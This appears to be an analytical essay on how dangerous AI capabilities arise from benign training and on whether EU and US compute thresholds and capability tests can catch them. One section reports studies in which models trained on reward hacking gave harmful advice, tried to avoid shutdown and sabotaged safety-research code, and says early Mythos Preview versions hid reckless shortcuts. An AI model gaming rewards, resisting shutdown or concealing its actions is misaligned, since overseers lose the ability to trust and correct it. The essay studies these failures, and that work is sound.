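Several studies of smaller models found evidence to the contrary. *Cyber-Zero* also tested SWE-agent-LM, a pair of models that other researchers had trained intensively to fix bugs in software projects. Before any security training, the larger one solved 12.7% of the security challenges on average, compared with 23.2% for a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size. The smaller one solved none. It often failed to follow the instructions, which the paper attributes to overfitting, meaning it had adapted too closely to its training tasks.

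The comparison is imperfect because SWE-agent-LM started from a coding version of Qwen, not from the general-purpose model. But the results were similar in the next stage of the experiment, when all the models trained on the same security examples. The larger SWE-agent-LM reached 26.3% and the general-purpose model 27.9%. At the smaller size, the scores were 16.7% and 16.8%. SWE-agent-LM's earlier training in bug-fixing gave it no visible head start. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) likewise says that training centred on code does not transfer effectively to security.

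Training a model to code can either raise or lower its security skill. *Feyospace-v1* (Li et al., September 2026), by a different group from the one behind GameSmith, compared two models that other developers had built from the same Qwen model with coding-oriented post-training. The original Qwen model solved 19.68% of the challenges in a collection from a university hacking competition. Ornith 1.5 solved 23.40%, and Nex-N2-mini solved only 4.79%. Li and colleagues think the outcome depends on whether the training examples happen to teach the kind of reasoning that security requires, but two models and one benchmark aren't enough to confirm this explanation.

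Meta built its Code World Model to write and reason about programs, and tested it before releasing it for anyone to download. The model outperformed open models of similar size at software engineering, but Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found its security skills comparable to or below those of three other open models. Given ten attempts at each task, it solved 10 of 40 professional capture-the-flag challenges and took over none of ten practice machines.

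The other three models were much larger, however. Qwen3-Coder, which also solved 10 of the 40 challenges, has 15 times as many parameters, so the smaller model's equal score could even be a sign that training on code had helped it. Meta also limited each attempt to 15 minutes and did not test what the smaller model could do if someone retrained it for attacks.

These findings are compatible with Anthropic's account, which attributes hacking ability to reasoning and autonomy as well as coding. To attack a network, a model must keep track of a plan, notice when a step has failed and try something else. Large models have become better at all of this. A small model that practises one style of bug-fixing may learn that style but lose some flexibility, much as SIMA 2 lost some of its skill at mathematics while learning to play games. The evidence therefore supports the claim that broad improvement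 in large models carries over to security, but not that all coding practice does. Narrow practice in small models may help, do nothing or do damage.

The cleanest check would again be to compare two versions of one model, differing only in their coding training, but outsiders could hardly afford that at the scale of Mythos Preview. A company that already saves its models at successive stages of training could run a similar check much more cheaply by testing each saved version.

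### A drug-discovery model pointed at toxicity

The best-known example from science is the drug-discovery experiment that Boine and Rolnick cited, which used a much narrower model. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described it in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). A small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, had software that proposed new molecules and scored them as possible medicines. Organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to consider how someone might misuse such technology. After the researchers reversed how the software scored toxicity, it produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, including some known chemical weapons.

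The software could do this because steering a search away from poisonous molecules requires predicting which ones are poisonous, and the same predictions can steer a search toward them. The dangerous ability was therefore part of the skill that its developers had wanted.

The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and high predicted toxicity doesn't show that a substance would work as a weapon or that anyone could produce it. They presented the experiment as a warning to their own field, where few people had thought about misuse. The US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that AI tools could help design toxins and other relatively simple molecules, but that making them would still require a laboratory.

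Since then, concern has spread to general-purpose models, which can both suggest a molecule and explain a procedure. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 10.2 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on its internal organic chemistry test. The company treats Opus 5 as capable of helping people make known chemical or biological weapons, but not new ones. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reached the same conclusion but called the judgement about new weapons "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thinks that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

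These classifications are partly precautionary, and they don't show how much of the ability came from scientific training and how much from textbooks and articles in the pre-training data. Chemistry and biology have no comparison like the one between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on Firefox, so the evidence that ordinary scientific training produces dangerous skills is weaker than the evidence for coding.

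### Factoring RSA-896 with a coding agent

RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. Researchers measure progress in factoring against a public list of such products, the RSA challenge numbers. The largest anyone had publicly factored was 829 bits long, a record that had stood since 2020.

*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, published by PostQuantum.com, reports that the factoring record was broken twice in September 2026. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with Devin, the company's coding agent. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source factoring software to run on graphics chips, and Lu and Weis ran it on otherwise idle machines.

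Adapting software to faster hardware is ordinary engineering. A good human team could have done it, but the agents made the work quicker and cheaper. The result matters for security only because of what the software does. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of data-centre graphics chips could now break 1024-bit keys. Most websites use keys of at least 2048 bits, which this approach is still far from being able to break, but older equipment may still depend on 1024-bit keys.

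### Capability and disposition

Harmless training can change what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on about a thousand examples of cheating at trivial tasks, such as writing a poem or a short function that satisfied the grader but not the request. After this training, GPT-4.1 sometimes gave harmful advice or tried to avoid being shut down in unrelated tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in a model that first read descriptions of ways to cheat and then learned to use them in real coding exercises. It later tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of tests, but telling it during training that cheating was acceptable largely stopped the bad behaviour from spreading. In its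 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model as its best-aligned so far but also probably its greatest alignment risk, because a rare lapse by a more capable model can do more damage. Anthropic had seen the model exploit loopholes to earn rewards during training, but could not tell how this would carry over to real use. Early versions later took reckless shortcuts when used inside the company, and in a few cases tried to hide them.

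### Which kind of transfer each case shows

The RSA record is a case of model transfer. Lu and Weis gave agents built for general programming a new target, apparently without further training. The agents did not need to develop a new skill, so testing their knowledge of cryptography would have missed much of the ability that mattered.

The drug-discovery experiment is also an example of model transfer, but the model's knowledge of toxicity was specific and dangerous from the start. Anyone who asked what the model had to know to find safe medicines could have foreseen the misuse.

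Mythos Preview is probably a case of skill transfer, and the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is better evidence of it. The skills are similar, since repairing software and attacking it overlap far more than playing Snake and solving geometry problems do. The transfer may also have depended on security knowledge from pre-training. But the ability to attack software was present before anyone sold the model, copied it or gave it a new purpose, and the worry about use-based rules depends on that. The harmless setting was everyday commercial programming rather than a game.

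## What can a training-compute threshold catch, and what does it miss?

A training-compute threshold can apply to a model such as Mythos Preview before anyone sells it or gives it a new purpose, because the developer of a very large model must count its training compute whether it plans to sell a game or a coding assistant. But the threshold can miss a skill added by a short extra round of training, which hardly changes the total compute.

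### Why lawmakers count compute

A compute threshold is harder to escape than a use-based rule, which a company can sometimes avoid by rewriting its sales material. Heim and Koessler point out that, with a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer that cuts compute gets a weaker model. By contrast, they note, a developer might be able to lower a model's benchmark score without making it much less capable.

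Training runs that use more compute also cost more. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Thresholds at that level therefore don't apply to most start-ups and university groups.

The third advantage of a compute threshold is that regulators can learn about a model before it is trained. Under the AI Act, a provider must estimate its compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that developers usually know this one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. There is no trained model to test at that point,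 so an early notice identifies a model for regulators to examine but gives them little other information.

Regulators mostly have to trust the compute figures they receive. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom has an independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies hold records that could help, and researchers have trained classifiers that distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested those classifiers against customers who try to hide their training runs.

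A compute threshold is useful only if compute is connected with ability. Across 231 language models that Erben and colleagues discuss, those with more training compute generally predicted text better. Compute also roughly predicts average performance over many tasks, but it doesn't reliably predict performance on any single one. This is a serious limitation because the worry about capabilities developed in harmless settings concerns particular skills, such as deception or breaking into computers, rather than average performance.

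### A worked example

The approximation introduced earlier, C ≈ 6 × N × D, suits language models in which every parameter helps to process every token. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

The European Commission's guidelines include calculations for eight unnamed models, one of which learned from 18 trillion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters and the same amount of data would need:

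C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The chips would cost roughly half a million dollars at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. The developer would need about 240 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP with a model of this size.

Whether a model passes a training-compute threshold depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters but stays below 10²³ FLOP because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens. Another has 600 million parameters and passes 10²³ FLOP because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

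Developers can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, running time and average utilisation. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts estimates that a provider believes are accurate to within 30%. Errors of this size can determine whether a borderline model crosses a threshold, but they are small compared with the hundredfold gap between the two European thresholds.

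### The European and American thresholds

The United States set its own thresholds in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations had to notify the government, share the results of safety tests and report how they protected the model's parameters from theft. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, according to the online overview *Compute Thresholds*. The US government revoked the order in January 2025.

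| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it means | Status | The 7-billion-parameter example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | Probably a general-purpose model, if it generates language or turns text into images or video | In use | Above |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk, for general-purpose models | In force | Below |
| US order, biological-sequence models | 10²³ | Reporting duties | Revoked | Not applicable |
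| US order, other models | 10²⁶ | Reporting duties | Revoked | Below |

The biological threshold was meant to catch narrow models that could be dangerous at a modest scale. Even the smallest version of ESM3, mentioned earlier, is above it. The same approach would be hard to apply to games. Officials could set a low threshold for biology because they already feared biological weapons, but they have no comparable reason to single out a strategy game, and the worry is that the danger would be unexpected.

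### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, but it is easy to measure. They argue that crossing a compute threshold should therefore trigger light, provisional duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. The test results should then determine which lasting safeguards the developer needs. The developer may have to take some precautions in the meantime, such as protecting the model from theft, but it should be able to drop them if they prove unnecessary.

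Other regulators already use thresholds to decide what needs closer assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then carries out a full ecological assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although user numbers don't show that a platform is harmful.

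Critics such as Sara Hooker, whose 2024 paper Heim and Koessler discuss, doubt that compute tracks risk closely enough and expect fixed thresholds to become obsolete quickly. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks a threshold's limited purpose. Their reply works better against false alarms than against misses. Later tests can clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold, but a dangerous model below it won't get those tests unless some other rule requires them.

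### How capability can grow below the line

Some models, like the drug-discovery software that generated candidate chemical weapons, need little compute because they do only one thing. Lowering the threshold would not bring them under the EU's systemic-risk rules, which cover only general-purpose models.

General models can also fall below a fixed threshold as training improves. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a model just under 10²⁵ FLOP today can do more than one just under it in 2023. Computing power is also getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. This pushes more companies over the threshold, including small ones, so a fixed threshold can produce more false alarms as well as more misses.

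Post-training is the route most relevant to games. Erben and colleagues describe work on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality artificial examples and raised its score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. Small models still seem to lack the flexibility to reason well across different subjects, so these results are better evidence that a little compute can produce a specialized model than a general one, though a model specialized in fraud would still be harmful.

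Experts disagree about whether to count post-training. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, because the known statistical relationships concern pre-training and developers would otherwise have to recalculate after every small adjustment. The AI Act includes it. DeepSeek spent about 20% of its compute on post-training for its reasoning model R1, and Erben and colleagues say they probably would not have foreseen such a shift a year earlier. Counting post-training is safer, because leaving it out would give developers a reason to move more of their training into that stage.

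In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's answers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer need not count the compute used to train the larger model. There is a practical case for this, because hundreds of small models can learn from the same larger one, and its full training compute would otherwise be counted for each of them. But the small model also gains some of the larger one's ability, as happened in the GameSmith experiments. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the developer must count the compute used to generate private training examples, including any it discards, but not the compute used to generate publicly available ones.

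The last route requires no further training. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or try a task many times and keep the best result. Suppose it succeeds in 30% of independent attempts, the rate at which Mythos Preview first captured AISI's simulated company network. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 97%

Real attempts are not fully independent, and an attacker has to survive the failures without being caught. Still, someone who can pay for ten attempts has a more dangerous tool than someone who can pay for one, even though the model and its training compute are the same. *Beyond Training* finds that the European and American thresholds and the emerging British approach attach no duties to compute used when a model runs. It suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴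 in a model that uses more compute at run time. These figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

### A small game-training run on an existing model

Most of the game experiments described earlier started with a model that someone else had trained. The European Commission treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb is that a change does this if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP when the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP when it doesn't.

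Stratagem's game training took about 30 hours on two data-centre chips. If both had run the whole time at 989 trillion operations per second, the top rated speed in the Commission's worked examples, they would have performed about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. The actual total was probably lower, because chips seldom reach their rated speed. The table compares this estimate with the amount of compute that would make the modifier a provider.

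| Original model | Limit for the modification (FLOP) | Limit compared with the game run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary general-purpose model, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | About 160 times larger |
| The 7-billion-parameter example | 2.5 × 10²³ | About 1,200 times larger |
| Model with systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 16,000 times larger |
| Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | About 60,000 times larger |

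Under the rule of thumb, a training run of this size would create no new duties for general-purpose models, even if it made the model much better at deceiving people. The Commission could in principle still apply its broader test, which is whether the model's capabilities have changed significantly. But someone would first have to notice the change, and the company that made it would have no duty to look for it.

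The rule also gives odd results for the largest models. A company could spend 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP modifying Llama 3.1-405B, more than enough to trigger the systemic-risk presumption for a new model, and stay below the one-third limit. The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model, and it did not want to discourage people from modifying small ones. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit.

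Crossing the threshold would not necessarily lead to safety testing either. The new provider's duties cover only its modification, so it would have to document the changes and the new training data and adopt a copyright policy for them. It would have to assess dangerous capabilities only if the original model carried systemic risk.

The obligations are different when the original developer does the game training. The Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle, and providers of models with systemic risk must keep assessing that risk throughout. If Meta trained its own largest model on a bargaining game, it would have to consider what the model had learned, whereas an independent studio running the same training on a downloaded copy would not. When a studio trains a model through the developer's online service, whether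 this duty applies may depend on who controls the parameters.

Self-play also complicates the count because most of the compute goes into playing, not learning. Erben and colleagues calculate that AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move in its practice games and only 10¹¹ to train on it. They would count both. The European Commission includes the compute used to generate private data in its 10²⁵ test, but its 10²³ test counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". If that phrase excludes the practice games, the 10²³ test could count about 500 times less compute than the 10²⁵ test for a system trained this way.

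### False alarms and a threshold from 2023

Epoch AI counts 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and 22 more that probably took less but might have reached that level. Its list ends around the middle of 2025, so the number is now higher. Epoch AI also looked for game-playing models at this scale and found none. The EU's threshold for safety testing, which is also 10²⁵ FLOP, would therefore not have applied to any known game agent, though it does apply to the largest commercial models, which learn skills from ordinary coding work.

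Outsiders can't determine exactly which models are above the threshold. Epoch AI describes only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. Where companies publish too little, it often infers compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. When it tried the method on Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which wrongly put the model above the threshold.

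A model above the threshold is a false alarm only if it poses little systemic risk, which Epoch AI's count doesn't measure. Erben and colleagues believe the list includes many false alarms, mainly older models that newer ones have overtaken. Each may still need officials' attention. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), roughly one for each model Epoch AI had found by mid-2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

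Under the AI Act, a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission says that this standard will rise as the field progresses. The provider must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue while officials decide. It can't avoid classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

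Erben and colleagues propose raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Of the 25 models with numerical compute estimates from Epoch AI, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. They also discuss keeping the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Based on Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that threshold would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which six of the 25 models reach. Some of the eight models without estimates might also meet either threshold.

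Whether regulators should raise or lower the compute threshold depends on its purpose. They would have to raise it as training runs grow if it is meant to track the leading companies, but lower it as training becomes more efficient if it is meant to cover every model with a given level of ability. The second purpose better fits the concern about capabilities developed in harmless settings, because a model that can help with fraud remains just as capable of it when another company builds a larger model, although better defences may reduce the damage. A higher threshold would make the workload manageable by exempting many capable models from the duty to test for such skills.

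The Commission can change the threshold by itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, and that tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. The European Parliament's summary of the Act, revised on 21 October after the Digital Omnibus, gives no new figure, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

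## Can tests of capability do better?

A regulator who wants to cover every model with a given level of ability could test for the ability instead of counting training operations. Such a rule could catch a small model that learned from a larger one, or a game agent with an unexpected ability, regardless of how much compute was used in training, but its accuracy would depend on the quality of the tests.

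To set up a capability trigger, officials or developers name a threshold, such as being able to talk strangers into handing over money, and choose tests for it. Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. If that performance reaches the threshold, extra duties apply.

Elicitation takes a lot of skill. A model might fail to break into a practice network with one attempt and no tools, but succeed with a command line, a code editor and a hundred attempts. Testers who stop too early will record the model as harmless. They can allow for this by setting the threshold below the level they fear, though this causes more false alarms.

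### Capability as the legal criterion

As written, the European rules on systemic risk already depend on capability. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that the model has these capabilities.

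High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model could therefore stop meeting the definition when competitors improve, even if its own capabilities stayed the same. The definition is also based on how advanced a model is rather than how dangerous it is.

The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientific experts. It must consider the criteria in *Annex XIII*, which in Better Regulation's copy begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of compute. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also mentions the number of users, scalability and access to tools. In its answers about AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's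 autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

An agent could learn autonomy in a simulated world. If it learned to pursue long plans in a game and could apply that skill widely, the Commission could designate the underlying model even if its training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model would still have to be general-purpose, and someone would have to bring it to the Commission's attention.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date (European Commission, *Article 52*). But neither the Commission's *General FAQ* nor its August 2026 announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, names any model it has designated as having systemic risk. In February, Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported that an internal document had given the designation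 criteria lower priority in the Commission's work. The 60-member scientific panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August.

The Commission now has a procedure for testing models itself. A regulation in force since 10 August covers how companies must give officials access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). But the Commission's capacity is limited. After the news about Mythos Preview, a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Access can also take time, as the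 title of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) indicates.

### Scoring generality across four domains

The Act doesn't specify which tests to use. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated outside experts working on this and related problems. One of their reports proposes a test of whether a model is general-purpose, and another proposes a test of whether it is among the most capable.

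Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, start from a list of 14 mental abilities and select four:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They recommend a collection of more than 16,000 test questions, each rated for how much it demands of every ability. A long story problem with easy sums, for example, demands a lot of comprehension but little reasoning. A language model assigns the ratings following written instructions. The model being tested then receives a score in each domain, equal to the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. When calculating the success rate at one level, testers leave out questions that are harder than that level in some other respect.

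Burden and colleagues want to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could solve a level 3 question and one in 100,000 a level 5 question. Checking level 5 directly would take roughly 100,000 volunteers, so they suggest testing people on easier questions and extrapolating.

The regulator can average the four scores and compare the result with a threshold. Burden and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to policymakers but think 4.0 would fit the law's idea of competence well. The table compares their published averages with two possible thresholds.

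| Model | Average score | General-purpose at 3.5? | General-purpose at 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.68 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.73 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |

GPT-4o scores just below 4.0, although Burden and colleagues give it as an example of a model that this threshold would include. Llama 3.1-405B would not count as general-purpose at 4.0 either, even though its training took almost four times the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A model with 14 billion parameters would count, because it learned to reason from a much larger one. The test therefore captures distilled models, which compute thresholds largely miss, but a regulator who relied on the test alone would exempt some very large models from the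 Act's duties.

Before any testing, Burden and colleagues exclude models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. This rules out traditional game agents such as AlphaZero and the Commission's hypothetical chess model. The instructions can be text, speech or a few demonstrations, so SIMA 2 and the hypothetical studio's talking characters would still be tested.

The tests would then leave out much of what these agents had practised. Planning, navigation, physical interaction and "mind modelling and social interaction" are on the longer list of 14 abilities, but none is among the chosen four. If a character had learned to bluff, the tests would not measure that directly. Burden and colleagues accept that other selections are defensible, so a regulator worried about games could add social interaction and planning.

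The way the scores are combined could also decide the outcome. Suppose an agent scores 5 in search and in reasoning but only 1 in each of the other domains. Its ordinary average is 3.0. The harmonic mean, which punishes weak scores more, is lower:

4 ÷ (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1 + 1/1) ≈ 1.7

The agent falls short of 4.0 with either average. But Burden and colleagues also discuss counting the domains in which a model passes. The agent would be general-purpose under a rule that requires two passes out of four, but not under one that requires three. The choice of average made little difference for the language models they examined, because those models were about equally good in every domain. Game training might produce much more uneven results.

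### One score from several benchmarks

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) addresses the higher category. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single number can summarise much of the difference between them. The paper calculates this number using principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of results along which the models differ most.

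For each benchmark, they take a model's result, subtract the sample's average, divide by a measure of how widely the results vary, and multiply by the weight from the analysis. In their example, which uses more than 30 models and four benchmarks, this simplifies to a formula in which the regulator multiplies each result by a fixed number for that benchmark, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

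| Benchmark | What it covers | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Difficult science | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Hard mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programming exercises | 1.98 |

Each result enters the sum as a fraction, so 70% becomes 0.70. The threshold is the score of a model that the regulator considers borderline. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an example, which gives a threshold of 0.99.

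Suppose the studio's model scores 70%, 45%, 50% and 85% on the four benchmarks, in that order. Its total is about 0.87, just below the threshold. If practice at games raised its mathematics score from 50% to 60%, a gain similar in size to some in the game studies, the total would rise to 1.10 and the model would qualify. If the same practice only made it better at deception, the total would stay at about 0.87.

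To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests, and testing stops at the next stage if the model scores low in science and mathematics. A chess program would not get past the first stage. SIMA 2 would probably score lower than the Gemini model it was built from, because game training made it worse at coding, mathematics and science. Its new ability to act in unfamiliar virtual worlds would not affect these four scores.

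For the final stage, Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend adding small sets of tasks in which a model works as an agent on software or machine learning. This would measure some of the persistence that seems to matter for hacking. But they choose benchmarks of general ability over tests of particular failures, and they leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying systemic risk under the Act. Both proposals are best understood as alternatives to compute for deciding which models need closer attention. Someone would still have to test those models for fraud, hacking or help with weapons.

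### What the developers promise to test

In their own safety frameworks, leading AI companies have set thresholds for dangerous abilities. These thresholds apply to a model regardless of its intended use, so they avoid the main weakness of use-based rules.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and it has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before releasing one. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and the safeguards must also be in place during its development.

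Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which, without further precautions, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list a few months earlier and left it to other policies. The studio's bargaining characters would therefore be a more obvious candidate for testing under Google DeepMind's framework than under OpenAI's.

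Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also links abilities to safeguards. In May 2025 the company applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because its tests couldn't rule out that the model would help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy once committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards fell behind, but in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic also publishes risk reports on its models.

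Mythos Preview shows how a capability trigger can work in practice. Anthropic tested the model before any general release and found that it could build working attacks on widely used software, without waiting for a criminal or a customer with a new purpose to reveal the ability. It then gave the model to selected defenders so that they could repair flaws first.

The case is less reassuring as an example for regulators, because Anthropic ran the tests, interpreted the results and decided what to do. A competitor with the same results could have released its model to everyone. European law now limits that freedom for models with systemic risk, and the European Commission lists weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among the dangers that providers of these models must address.

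### Dangers that nobody thought to test for

A list of dangerous abilities reflects what its authors already fear. Hacking was on the list before Mythos Preview, so Anthropic and AISI had tests ready. The teams that trained language models on Snake and poker reported no such tests. If training on a game gave a model a harmful ability that no one had anticipated, a capability trigger would miss it, just as a use-based rule would.

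Defenders of testing can reply that the categories are broad. If a model learned to defraud pensioners by playing a strategy game, that ability would still fall under manipulation, even if nobody had expected the game to produce it. Evaluators can also use a general score to pick out a model for closer study before anyone knows what is wrong with it.

The method that Burden and colleagues recommend can also predict how a model will do on unfamiliar tasks. Testers rate the demands of the new task and compare them with the model's past results. Given one task that a model will solve and another that it will fail, the method ranks them correctly at least 85% of the time. A regulator could use it to estimate a model's chances of succeeding at a new kind of fraud without first building a full test, though someone would still need to describe the fraud.

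### Abilities added after the test

A model's abilities can grow after testing ends. Burden and colleagues point out that web search lets a model find information it lacks, and a calculator makes up for poor arithmetic. They want regulators to specify in advance which tools a model may use in a test. This makes comparisons fair, but a customer can later connect the model to other tools. The developer can also update the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview between AISI's two rounds of tests.

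Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding state its assumptions and expire when any of them stops being true. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as company governance periodically, reassess after a new release or serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

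This answer works well for a model that its developer runs on its own servers, but less well for one that anyone can download, because a studio that trains a private copy on a bargaining game might never tell the original developer's auditors about it.

### Benchmarks that stop working

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, because a test can't distinguish between the leading models once they all get nearly full marks. Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated once the three best models come within one percentage point of its maximum. They thought HumanEval might have reached that stage by May 2025, before their report appeared.

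SWE-bench Verified, which they proposed for testing coding agents, has done no better. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because some of its problems had appeared in models' training data and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend replacing saturated benchmarks and updating the thresholds every six months. This is feasible for the tests because the proposal limits each one to roughly $1,000 and three days of a skilled person's time. The law is harder to update, and the Commission has yet to change a compute threshold chosen in 2023. Burden and colleagues' demand ratings should stay useful for longer, because officials can add harder questions without changing the scale.

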